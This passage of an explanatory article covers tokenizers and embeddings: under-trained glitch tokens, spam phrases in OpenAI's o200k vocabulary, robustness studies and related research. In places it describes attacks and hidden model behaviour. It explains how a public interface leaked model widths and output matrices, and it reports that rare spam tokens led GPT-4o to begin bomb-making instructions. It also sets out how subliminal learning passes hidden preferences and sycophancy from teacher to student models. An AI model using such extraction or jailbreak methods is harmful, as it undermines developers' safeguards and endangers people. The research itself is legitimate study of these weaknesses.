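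Take a model whose vectors have two numbers. Its internal state alternates between (2, 1) and (2, −1), so the average is (2, 0). An unused token starts at (0.3, 0.4), the learning rate is 0.5, and the model gives the token a probability of 0.1 each time. The first step subtracts 0.5 × 0.1 × (2, 1) = (0.1, 0.05), which leaves (0.2, 0.35). The next subtracts (0.1, −0.05), which leaves (0.1, 0.4). The second number is back where it started, and the first has fallen by 0.2. After 30 steps at this rate, the output row is (−2.7, 0.4). (In a real model the probability falls along with the score, so the drift slows down.)

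If the token's input vector also starts at (0.3, 0.4), and λ is 0.1 where weight decay applies, the three designs end up like this:

| Design | Input vector after 30 steps | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Tied (ignoring weight decay) | (−2.7, 0.4) | 2.73 |
| Separate, no weight decay | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |
| Separate, with weight decay | (0.06, 0.09) | 0.11 |

After 300 steps, the last vector would have a length of about 0.0000001.

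Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* with four small models that differed only in tying and in weight decay on the embeddings. They added 500 vocabulary entries that never appeared in the training text. In the model with separate matrices and weight decay, the input vectors for all 500 entries shrank to about 41% of their starting length in 3,000 steps, as the formula predicts. In the other three models, these vectors kept a normal size.

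Published models train for much longer, about 1.2 million steps in the case of OLMoE-1B-7B. That model has 251 input vectors of nearly zero length, and 250 of them are about 3.4 × 10<sup>−12</sup> long, the order of magnitude that the formula predicts. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the model's training data.

### Two indicators for two designs

Land and Bartolo used these traces to choose which tokens to test in the survey described earlier. For models with tied embeddings, Land and Bartolo measure how closely a token's row points in the same direction as rows that are known to be unused. They average the known rows into a reference vector *u* and compute the cosine distance:

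*C<sub>i</sub>* = 1 − (*w<sub>i</sub>* · *u*) / (|*w<sub>i</sub>*| |*u*|)

A cosine distance near 0 means that two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and a distance of 1 means that they are at right angles. Suppose another unused token in the example above starts at (−0.4, 0.3), at a right angle to the first. The same drift moves it to (−3.4, 0.3), and the cosine distance between the two tokens falls from 1 to about 0.002. A token that the model often has to predict would be pulled towards the states that precede it and end up far from both.

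Someone has to supply the reference tokens, which can be placeholders such as "unused_token123" or single bytes that never occur in valid text. *MUTANT* (2025), which describes a tokenizer for Indian languages, added dummy tokens to its tied models for this purpose.

For models with separate matrices, Land and Bartolo use the length of the input vector, since a short vector suggests an under-trained token. This method needs no reference tokens, but it depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so its unused input vectors didn't shrink, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output matrix instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay applies only to weights used in the current step. The lengths of their unused vectors stay well above zero but are still short enough to help identify under-trained tokens.

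In the output matrix, a row's length would be a poor guide to whether it is unused, because unused rows drift away instead of shrinking. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with input vectors near zero, and 92% of them had output rows longer than 0.3 times the median length.

### Does tying affect safety, or only detection?

Land and Bartolo's counts can't show whether tying the matrices affects the number of under-trained tokens. Among tied models, they confirmed 75 such tokens in Cohere's Command R+ and 3,161 in Gemma 2B, although the two vocabularies are almost the same size. Counts for models with separate matrices range from 6 in Jamba to 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B. Even within the Gemma family, the count varies about fourfold, with only 800 in Gemma 7B. The models differ in size and often in training data, so any effect of tying would be hard to isolate.

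Liu and colleagues audited 291 published model repositories for tokens that ordinary text can produce and whose input vectors are shorter than one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate matrices and in none of the 101 tied models. Tying therefore seems to prevent near-zero input vectors, but it doesn't prevent under-training, since GPT-2 is tied and still has glitch tokens.

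A near-zero vector does little harm to further training in a standard Transformer, where the first attention layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. Some newer models replace part or all of the attention with "gated" layers, which keep a running summary of the text and use a gate, controlled by the current token, to determine what they read from it. A token with a near-zero vector almost closes the gate in layer after layer, and during further training its gradient can grow by a factor of more than 10<sup>30</sup>. Training software normally limits the size of each update by adding up the squares of all gradients and scaling the gradients down if the total is too large. A gradient this large makes the total overflow to infinity, so the scaling factor becomes zero and the model learns nothing from that batch, without any error message.

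When Liu and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu text, about 20% of the steps were lost in this way. Samples of English web text, code and mathematics never contained the affected tokens. If a developer trains a gated model to refuse harmful requests in Telugu, some of that training might have no effect. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text and didn't test refusals. The fault doesn't affect training that leaves the embeddings frozen, and three lines of code that limit the embedding gradients separately removed it.

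So the right test for faulty tokens depends on whether a model ties its embeddings, and in gated models tying can affect later training. None of these studies compares refusals in two models that differ only in tying, so a direct effect on safety remains a guess.

### Overlapping rows and hidden preferences

The output matrix may also help to pass preferences from one model to another. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of transfer and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves owls, have it continue sequences of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the same base model, on the numbers alone. The student often outputs "owl" when asked for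 its favorite animal.

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that "token entanglement" causes this. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the idea, making one token more likely unavoidably makes some unrelated tokens more likely too. If the internal state shifts by Δ, the score of token *j* changes by *w<sub>j</sub>* · Δ, where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the token's row in the output matrix. The matrix has far more rows than columns, so the rows can't all be at right angles to each other. A shift that favors "owl" therefore also favors any number whose row points in a similar direction. The teacher writes those numbers slightly more often, and a student that learns to write them may shift back towards "owl".

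The most direct test comes from Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. Madl trained teachers to favor a single token, such as "seven", and trained students to match the teachers' probabilities for every token except that one. The student's probability for the missing token still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5 in Pythia-410M, which has separate matrices, and to 0.6 in a tied Qwen model. Two interventions on Pythia point to overlapping rows as the cause:

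- Madl changed the favored token's output row so that it was at right angles to its closest neighbours. The probability fell below 0.001, while an equally large edit in random directions did nothing.
- Leaving the 100 closest neighbours out of the student's training as well cut the probability from 0.49 to 0.03. Leaving out 100 other tokens of similar frequency had no effect.

This is good evidence for a preference about one token, but weaker evidence for the original experiment. With number sequences, Madl found the same mechanism for a favorite digit, but the probability reached only 0.017, and Madl doesn't claim that entanglement is the main mechanism in that setting. Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

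Sycophancy, or agreeing with users' false claims, is closer to a safety problem, and it seems to pass from teacher to student in a different way. Madl's student models acquired 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even though their training left out words of agreement and correction. When the training also left out those words' neighbours, the figure was still 59%. When Madl combined parts of different models, the sycophancy depended on which model supplied the inner layers, not on which supplied the output matrix.

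It is also unclear how often subliminal learning would happen in practice. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a training method that adds small matrices to a model and leaves its own weights unchanged. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and often little when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues dispute that it is an artifact, since training all the weights also transferred a teacher's preference for cats when they used far more data. With 25,800 number sequences, the smallest LoRA adapter made the student name cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights.

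This evidence doesn't show that tying makes the problem worse. Madl found the effect in both a tied and an untied model, and the two also differ in family, tokenizer and architecture. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that nearly all the models whose input vectors overlap most are tied, but token entanglement depends on the output rows, which every model has.

### How an interface revealed a model's width

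The same shortage of dimensions once let outsiders measure the width of models whose developers kept their design secret. Suppose a model has internal states of two numbers and three tokens with output rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third token's score is then the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who sees enough lists of scores can work out that only two of the three scores are independent, so the model's width is 2. In a real model, as more score lists are collected, the number of independent ones stops growing once it reaches the width.

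Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to OpenAI's models through the public interface. They reconstructed the full lists of scores, which the interface didn't show, by adjusting the scores of chosen tokens and reading the probabilities of the most likely ones. For one or two dollars each, they found widths of 1,024 for the model ada and 2,048 for babbage. For under $20 they also recovered both output matrices, up to an unknown linear transformation. OpenAI confirmed these widths, as well as the widths the group found for two GPT-3.5 models, which it asked them not to publish.

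Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer and knew of no way to extend the attack to deeper layers. In a model with tied embeddings, though, the recovered matrix would also be the input matrix, so the attack would reveal a little more.

After the group told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their interfaces, which made it impossible or more expensive. The paper doesn't describe the exact changes, but its suggested defenses include removing the option to adjust scores, or refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities. Neither requires retraining the model, though customers lose a feature that some of them used for legitimate purposes.

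## OpenAI's 200,000-token vocabulary, from GPT-4o to GPT-6

OpenAI could change the interface that revealed its models' widths, but its vocabulary is public, and customers use it to count tokens. The current vocabulary, o200k, has about 200,000 entries and was released with GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. A day later, a graduate student noticed that most of its longest Chinese entries were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. OpenAI kept using it in later models.

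### What the larger vocabulary gained

GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 entries. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) doesn't explain why OpenAI doubled that number, but it compares the old and new token counts for one greeting in 20 languages. The Gujarati version fell from 145 tokens to 33, the Chinese from 34 to 24 and the English from 27 to 24. Gujarati had needed more than five times as many tokens as English, and now needed about 1.4 times as many. In a longer test on Indian languages by Microsoft, Malayalam fell from an average of 4,775 tokens to 957, while Manipuri didn't improve.

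Deedy Das, an AI investor quoted in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), estimated that about a quarter of the new vocabulary entries are in languages other than English. Das expected costs in those languages to fall but did not expect dramatically better answers.

### How spam became part of the vocabulary

The student was Tianle Cai of Princeton University, who posted the 100 longest Chinese entries online. Only three of them were common enough for everyday conversation, and the longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch". The longest Chinese entries in GPT-4's vocabulary had been ordinary terms such as "life cycles". Das checked the longest Hindi and Bengali entries in o200k and did not find this problem.

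BPE selects tokens only by frequency, and spam is far more repetitive than ordinary writing. *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a news page in a public web corpus where one gambling phrase appears 67 times, in blocks of text above and below the article. A phrase that appears once per page would need 67 pages to reach the same count.

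Spammers also plant such text on respectable sites so that search engines will index it. MIT Technology Review mentions a US National Institutes of Health search page that listed a Chinese porn site whose name appears in at least five GPT-4o tokens. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the usual splitting of text at spaces doesn't stop a whole slogan from merging into one token. If the developers clean the model's training text but not the tokenizer's, the slogan can become a glitch token, as the Reddit usernames did.

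Zhang and colleagues had six experts review the entries with more than two Chinese characters, and the experts labelled 773 as polluted. Of these, 459 relate to gambling and 219 to adult content. The rest are mostly phrases from video sites and stray text. The definition is broad enough to include "watch online", but GPT-4's vocabulary has no polluted entries by the same definition. An automatic detector found 48 polluted entries in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models.

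The group then asked OpenAI's models to repeat these phrases, with ordinary Chinese tokens for comparison:

| Model | Vocabulary | Ordinary tokens repeated | Polluted tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4's | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | o200k | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | o200k | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | o200k | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | o200k | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's tokenizer splits the same phrases into shorter, ordinary pieces, and the model repeated every phrase correctly, so the phrases aren't hard to copy in themselves. Most of the newer models are more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, yet they failed on 40 to 63% of the polluted entries.

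Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer the makeup of OpenAI's training data from the vocabulary. BPE numbers its entries roughly in the order it creates them, so a lower number means a more frequent string. The Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress is entry 185,946. Using the relation between entry number and frequency in open corpora, they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. They then added such pages to the Pile, an open training corpus, at that ratio and built a new tokenizer, in which the name became entry 181,497. Other ratios gave clearly different numbers.

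So a fairly small share of spam can produce an entry like this. The experiment can't confirm the share in OpenAI's own data, which may differ a lot from the Pile. The group also estimated that the name occurred about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", which looks too high. The greeting is entry 188,633, so close to the name in the order that the two should have had similar counts when BPE merged them.

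### From open weights to GPT-5

The GlitchPatch paper, by Tang and colleagues, lists GPT-5 among the models with glitch tokens and has stronger evidence for this than for GPT-6. It cites an experiment that Lennart Finke published in September 2025, a month after OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models. These models use o200k, as GPT-5 does, so Finke could examine gpt-oss's embedding vector for every entry in GPT-5's vocabulary.

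The two gpt-oss models have separate input and output matrices, so unused entries should have short input vectors. Finke found a group of short vectors, but many of the suspicious entries had long ones. Among entries with characters outside the basic Latin set, the longest vectors belonged largely to Chinese spam phrases and fragments of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Their lengths were around 195 to 214, compared with 244 for " code", one of the longest among English entries. Finke couldn't explain this. Land and Bartolo's method would suggest searching only for short vectors in such a model, which would have missed these entries.

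Finke took the 50 Chinese entries with the longest vectors and asked GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and the two gpt-oss models to translate each one into English and name its language. Each model answered four times per entry. The published results list 49 entries. GPT-5 got 18 of them right every time, 19 wrong every time, and the other 12 right only some of the time. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, served as a control and always answered correctly.

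The model receives only an entry's number, not the characters in it. So if GPT-5 reliably translates entry 162,657 as a phrase about watching explicit videos, it must have learned the meaning from training text that contained the phrase. All five models translated two entries correctly every time. One is the name of a Chinese website for military enthusiasts, and the other is a phrase for a type of adult film.

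It is much less clear where the models saw these phrases. Finke counted how many search hits each phrase had on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared this with the number of correct answers from the GPT models. The rank correlation was 0.448, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. GitHub hosts some spam, but also lists of phrases that content filters should block, so a model could have learned a pornographic phrase from one of these lists without any adult website in its training data. Finke also points out that the correlation doesn't prove that GitHub was the source, since a phrase with many hits there may be common across the internet.

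The failures are harder to interpret, because an entry that GPT-5 never translated may be absent from its training data or may have occurred too rarely for the model to learn it. Finke also selected the entries by vector length, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of the whole vocabulary GPT-5 mishandles.

The release of gpt-oss exposed faults in GPT-5, much as other open models had helped Land and Bartolo test GPT-4. The spam phrases had been public since 2024, but the gpt-oss weights made it possible to rank the 200,000 vocabulary entries and pick a few dozen worth testing, which GPT-5's interface doesn't allow. Results don't always carry over between the models. GPT-5 always translated a phrase meaning "official lottery purchase site", for example, while gpt-oss-120b never did. But testing a short list on a closed model costs very little. Finke advises laboratories to keep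 uncommon strings out of their vocabularies.

It is less certain whether the spam entries also weaken refusals. Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4o normally declined to give instructions for making a bomb but would start giving them after a prompt with these rare phrases. A separate safety system blocked the answer shortly before it was complete. Geng didn't publish the tests, and there is no comparison with equally odd prompts made of ordinary tokens. The tests are a reason to investigate, but we can't estimate from them how often such prompts would work.

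### GPT-6 and the change at Anthropic

The evidence that GPT-6 still uses o200k is indirect but fairly strong. Willison reports an experiment by William Liu, who compared token counts for 31 test texts across seven models (GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 family and the three GPT-6 models). The counts were identical for every text and totaled 44,794 tokens per model. When Willison wrote about the experiment, OpenAI had not confirmed that the tokenizer was the same.

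Two independently built vocabularies would almost never give the same token counts for all 31 texts, so GPT-6's vocabulary must be at least nearly identical to GPT-5.5's. But the experiment wouldn't detect a change to entries that none of the texts contain, so OpenAI could have replaced several hundred spam phrases without affecting the counts.

Anthropic, by contrast, changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and said the same text could take up to 35% more tokens. The only reason it gave in the announcement was that the new tokenizer "improves how the model processes text". The announcement doesn't describe any fault in the old tokenizer, give the size of either vocabulary, or connect the change with safety. It does say that token use improved overall on an internal coding test, but that result reflects the model's other changes as well as the new tokenizer.

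Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, also uses the new tokenizer. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) gives an outside measurement of the change, comparing Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The English text went from 2,356 tokens to 3,341, an increase of 42%, and the Spanish text grew by a third. The simplified Chinese text barely changed, from 3,334 to 3,360. The English and Chinese texts now take almost the same number of tokens, mainly because the English count rose.

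English token sequences could be longer because Anthropic removed many long English entries from the vocabulary, or because it now splits text more strictly before merging. The counts fit both explanations. If Anthropic removed long, rare entries, the number of glitch tokens may have fallen too, but that is a guess.

### Does a larger vocabulary mean more glitch tokens?

A larger vocabulary has to include rarer strings. Zhang and colleagues start their estimates from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If vocabulary entries followed the law exactly, entry 200,000 would occur half as often as entry 100,000. The frequency of the entry at rank *r* would be

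*f*(*r*) = 1 / (*r* · *H*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200,000 ≈ 12.8

By this formula, the rarer half of the vocabulary would account for only about 5% of all tokens in the text. But in a trillion tokens of training text, even the last entry would occur about 390,000 times, which should be plenty to learn from. So size alone is unlikely to leave an entry under-trained, though a larger vocabulary has more rare entries that can go missing when developers filter the model's training text. (Real vocabularies only roughly follow the law, and leftover fragments of longer entries are an exception to it.)

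The ten models in the GlitchPatch survey give no simple relation between size and the share of glitch tokens:

| Models | Vocabulary size | Glitch tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 6,240 | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (two models) | 128,256 | 15,878 and 22,026 | 12.4% and 17.2% |
| Deepseek-vl2 | 129,280 | 20,426 | 15.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 154,880 | 20,444 | 13.2% |
| Qwen (three models) | 248,320 | 29,451 to 35,261 | 11.9% to 14.2% |
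| Gemma 4 (two models) | 262,144 | 36,045 and 48,287 | 13.8% and 18.4% |

The smallest vocabulary has the highest share of glitch tokens but the fewest of them. Someone looking for a string that breaks a model has about five times as many to choose from in Qwen3.8-27B as in Mistral-7B. For an ordinary user, how often glitch tokens appear in real text matters more, and neither column measures that.

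These results do not show that small vocabularies cause glitch tokens. The two Llama models use the same vocabulary, but their shares of glitch tokens differ by almost five percentage points, and the same is true of the two Gemma models. That is more than half the gap between the highest and lowest shares in the survey. Mistral-7B is also older and smaller than most of the other models, which probably hurts its results on the spelling and counting tests. On Land and Bartolo's narrower test, a closely related Mistral model had a smaller share than Llama 3 8B.

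Research on finding the best vocabulary doesn't resolve this, because it aims at compression. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) takes the vocabulary size as given and looks for the entries that encode a sample of text in the fewest tokens. The method found an optimal solution in some settings, but existing methods were often within 1% of it, and a developer can make up for a less efficient tokenizer with a slightly larger vocabulary. Pickled ML also cautions that the optimum for the sample may do worse on new text. This work doesn't measure refusals or any other safety property, and its compression measure would favor including a gambling slogan that occurs often enough in the sample.

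## Tokenizer type: models that differ only in their tokenizer

A tokenizer that compresses text well may still leave a model easy to confuse, but comparing released models can mislead readers about the tokenizer's effect. Altıntaş and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B questions containing typing errors, odd characters and similar changes. Accuracy fell by 17% in the Qwen model and 21% in the Llama model. The tokenizers probably didn't cause this gap, because when the researchers trained two new models that differed only in which of the two tokenizers they used, both lost 26%.

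### Fourteen models with one difference

The two new models are among the fourteen in TokSuite, which Altıntaş and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting its embeddings, and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The tokens are 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The tokenizers come from existing models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

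The fourteen models' embedding matrices have different rows because their vocabularies differ. To give the models the same starting weights, the researchers merged the vocabularies into one list, generated a starting vector for every entry, and gave each model the vectors for its own entries. An entry that several vocabularies share therefore starts with the same vector in each of those models.

The test has about 5,000 multiple-choice items. It starts from questions that nearly all the models can answer, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated 40 of these and wrote altered versions of the kind that real users might type. The score is the relative loss of accuracy, so a model that falls from 90% to 72% loses 20%. These are some of the results:

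| Change to the text | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters in English (a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a") | 11% | XGLM, Phi-3: 3% | Aya: 28% |
| Typing errors in English ("doctro") | 15% | TokenMonster, Llama 3.2: 8% | GPT-4o: 24% |
| Missing marks in Turkish ("s" for "ş") | 16% | TokenMonster: −4% | GPT-2: 30% |
| Missing accents in Italian | 18% | GPT-4o: 9% | Comma, Phi-3: 24% |
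| LaTeX, a notation for formulas | 22% | mBERT: 14% | XGLM: 29% |
| Optional vowel marks added to Farsi | 41% | TokenMonster: 21% | Llama 3.2: 60% |
| Unicode styling, such as circled letters | 53% | XGLM: 11% | Comma, mBERT: 61% |
| Chinese in Latin letters | 60% | ByT5: 46% | GPT-2, GPT-4o: 67% |

(Names refer to the tokenizers. A negative loss means that accuracy rose.)

Small changes in notation can greatly affect whether models recognize a unit. All fourteen models recognized `m^3` as a unit of volume, but only eight recognized it with LaTeX's dollar signs (`$m^3$`), and only two when the 3 was also in curly braces (`$m^{3}$`).

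The effect of the tokenizer appears in the differences between models, not in their average losses, because some changes would confuse any model of this size. For example, replacing "week" with "weak" made six of the fourteen models fail a question about the days in a week, although each word has its own token. With Unicode styling, thirteen of the models lose between 51% and 61%, so the choice among their tokenizers hardly matters. XGLM avoids such a large loss because its tokenizer first converts styled characters into plain ones. As a result, the model can't write such characters or distinguish "m²" from "m2".

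### ByT5 and TokenMonster

TokenMonster loses the least, 17% averaged over all the kinds of change, while the other thirteen lose between 22% and 27%. It has only 32,000 entries, all learned from English text, and its algorithm looks ahead and revises its cuts instead of always applying merges in order. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does best because it is more consistent. Many tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster treats them as one.

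ByT5's tokenizer, which uses bytes, loses 22% on average and does especially well on misspellings. When someone types "doctro" instead of "doctor", GPT-4o's tokenizer produces two tokens, "doct" and "ro", instead of one, while ByT5's sequence only has two letters swapped.

However, relative losses can make weak models look better than they are. TokenMonster answered only 76% of the unaltered questions correctly, the lowest share of the fourteen, and ByT5 was next with 80%. Applying the average losses to these scores gives about 63% on altered questions for TokenMonster and 62% for ByT5. Llama 3.2's tokenizer starts at 87%, loses 26% of that and ends up at 64%. These are rough estimates, because the two averages weight the questions differently. A user who makes typing errors would get about as many correct answers from any of the three.

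### The same number of tokens, but not the same text

The fourteen models also saw different amounts of text, because each trained on the same number of tokens and a token covers more text in some tokenizers than in others. The ByT5 model saw 100 GB, TokenMonster 216 GB, Gemma 2 471 GB and XGLM 477 GB. Seeing less text could explain why ByT5 and TokenMonster started from lower accuracy, and it makes their small losses in accuracy harder to interpret.

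Altıntaş and colleagues checked this by retraining four models on identical text. Losses were 23–25%, compared with 22–26% before, and they conclude that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness. That seems right for these four, but the check left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, where the question matters most. Comma's loss rose from 22% to 24%, so it no longer had the smallest loss. Gaps this small mean little anyway, since the Llama 3.2 model lost 24% and 27% when the researchers retrained it from two other random starting points.

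TokSuite also concludes that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size or training. The evidence on size is fairly good, since models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and the same tokenizer lost 26%, 26% and 22%. The evidence on training is weaker, because the released Qwen3 base models lost 11–17%, while the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer lost 26%. That difference is about as large as the full range across the fourteen tokenizers.

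### 123 models and a disputed measure

A larger study covers more languages but uses a different measure. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers, most of which have about 128,000 entries, and compared the models on 31 languages. Their main measure is bits per byte, which describes how well a model predicts a text. Each token contributes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. The score is the total number of bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, and lower is better.

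Changing the tokenizer affected this score more than changing the random starting point did, in every language. No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 were best in at least one. The choice mattered more for languages with less training text. Of the 25 single changes tested, building the vocabulary from English text alone worsened the score most. Covering all 31 languages instead of the six largest improved the score in 30 of them, without measurably worsening it in English.

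In these experiments, giving small languages more of the text from which the vocabulary is built made their scores worse. Tamil, which received the largest share in one test, got worse by 0.267 bits per byte, more than any other language. When the models trained on a larger corpus without repeating any text, the damage was about half as large (0.14). Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little Tamil text to learn the added vocabulary entries. That would be the same mismatch between vocabulary and training text that produces glitch tokens, though they didn't count any.

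Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, dispute the common belief that bits per byte treats all tokenizers equally. The score is a product:

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token)

An untrained model gives each of its *V* vocabulary entries the same probability, so its loss is log<sub>2</sub> *V* bits per token. With 256 entries and one token per byte, the score is 1 × 8 = 8 bits per byte. With 65,536 entries and four bytes per token, it is 1/4 × 16 = 4. The second model scores twice as well before any training because its vocabulary already has entries for frequent strings. With real tokenizers of 200,000 entries, Schaeffer and Koyejo found a gap of 0.88 bits per byte between ordinary BPE and a variant that lets tokens include spaces between words. Training must remove most of this kind of advantage, since the trained models of Meister and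 colleagues usually differ by hundredths of a bit. It isn't clear how much of those small differences remains from the gap before training.

They also prove that no measure can avoid the problem entirely, because none can have all three properties we might want: only the true distribution of text gets the best score, models with the same predictions score the same, and all untrained models tie. A measure with the first two properties has to distinguish between different predictions, and untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions, so they can't all tie.

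A better score also doesn't guarantee better answers. Suppose a model gives the four options of a question a total probability of 0.1, including 0.06 for the correct one. Its loss on the correct answer is 4.1 bits, and it chooses that answer. Another model gives the options a total of 0.8, including 0.24 for the correct one and 0.4 for a wrong one. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, at 2.1 bits, but it chooses the wrong one. The second model is better at predicting that one of the options will follow but worse at choosing between them. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 49 released models, including TokSuite's, and found that changing the tokenizer mostly affected how well the models predicted that one of the options would follow. In a separate set of models with 85 tokenizers, bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on a mathematics test, and even less on tests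 of grammar and programming.

### Where the studies agree and clash

All three works find that changing only the tokenizer can change a model's measured performance. They also find that a tokenizer that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

TokSuite and the larger study measure different things, so their results on English-only vocabularies do not contradict each other. TokSuite measures how much accuracy a model loses when the text changes, and an English-only tokenizer, TokenMonster, was the most robust. The larger study used bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and English-only text did the most damage there. TokenMonster's low accuracy on unaltered questions fits both results.

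Meister and colleagues describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it isn't. The study is still useful because it kept vocabularies at a similar size, which limits the problem, and because accuracy also varied between tokenizers by more than random variation would explain in 21 of the 24 languages with a grammar test. But small differences in bits per byte between unlike tokenizers are weak evidence that one gives a better model.

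### One word, many cuts

As with "hug" earlier, a vocabulary usually allows several cuts of the same text, and their number grows quickly with length. "dogs" has three gaps between its letters, and each gap can have a cut or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities:

- dogs
- d·ogs, do·gs, dog·s
- d·o·gs, d·og·s, do·g·s
- d·o·g·s

A string of *n* characters has 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> cuts if every piece is in the vocabulary. Twenty characters already allow 524,288. Real vocabularies lack many of the pieces. To count the cuts that remain, let *N*(*j*) be the number of ways to cut the first *j* characters, with *N*(0) = 1. Then

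*N*(*j*) = Σ *N*(*i*), over every *i* < *j* for which characters *i* + 1 to *j* form a vocabulary entry.

If the vocabulary holds only d, o, g, s, do, dog and dogs, then "d", "do", "dog" and "dogs" can be split into tokens in 1, 2, 3 and 4 ways, respectively.

Models usually train only on the canonical tokenization, and people who type text into a chatbot can't choose another. But GlitchPatch uses other tokenizations to repair glitch tokens, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) points out that they also arise when developers trim or replace a finished model's vocabulary.

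Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three models on 20 English benchmarks with randomly chosen cuts and with text split into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar test in 27 languages. The table shows how much of their accuracy the models lost:

| Model | Test | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
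| OLMo 2 7B | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |

Llama 3.1 appears in both tests and loses about twice as much across the 27 languages as in English, though the tests used different tasks. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when they used only cuts with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer sequences are not the main cause.

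Sometimes splitting the text into different tokens even improves a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100·000·0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The ability to answer unusually split questions sensibly appears in post-training. Given a question split into characters, models that had only been pre-trained replied with garbled words such as "haviin". Zheng and colleagues think that models treat unusual splits as misspellings. A pre-trained model continues a text in the same style, so it misspells too, whereas a model trained for conversation answers in its own style.

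### Training on random cuts

Developers can also train a model on several different splits of the same word. The best-known method is BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced in *BPE-Dropout* (2019). During training, the tokenizer skips each possible merge with probability *p*, usually 0.1, at every merge step. It skips none when the trained model is in use.

The word "hug" from the five-word corpus needs two merges (u + g, then h + ug). With *p* = 0.1, BPE-dropout skips the first merge in 10% of cases and returns h·u·g. In another 9% (0.9 × 0.1), it makes the first merge but skips the second, and returns h·ug. The remaining 81% give the whole word. The fragment "ug", which never appeared as a token in the ordinary version of this corpus, now appears regularly. Judging from the method rather than from measured results, BPE-dropout might therefore prevent some glitch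 tokens that are leftover fragments, although it couldn't help with a username that is missing from the training text.

Experiments have mostly added random cuts late, in fine-tuning, and the results are mixed:

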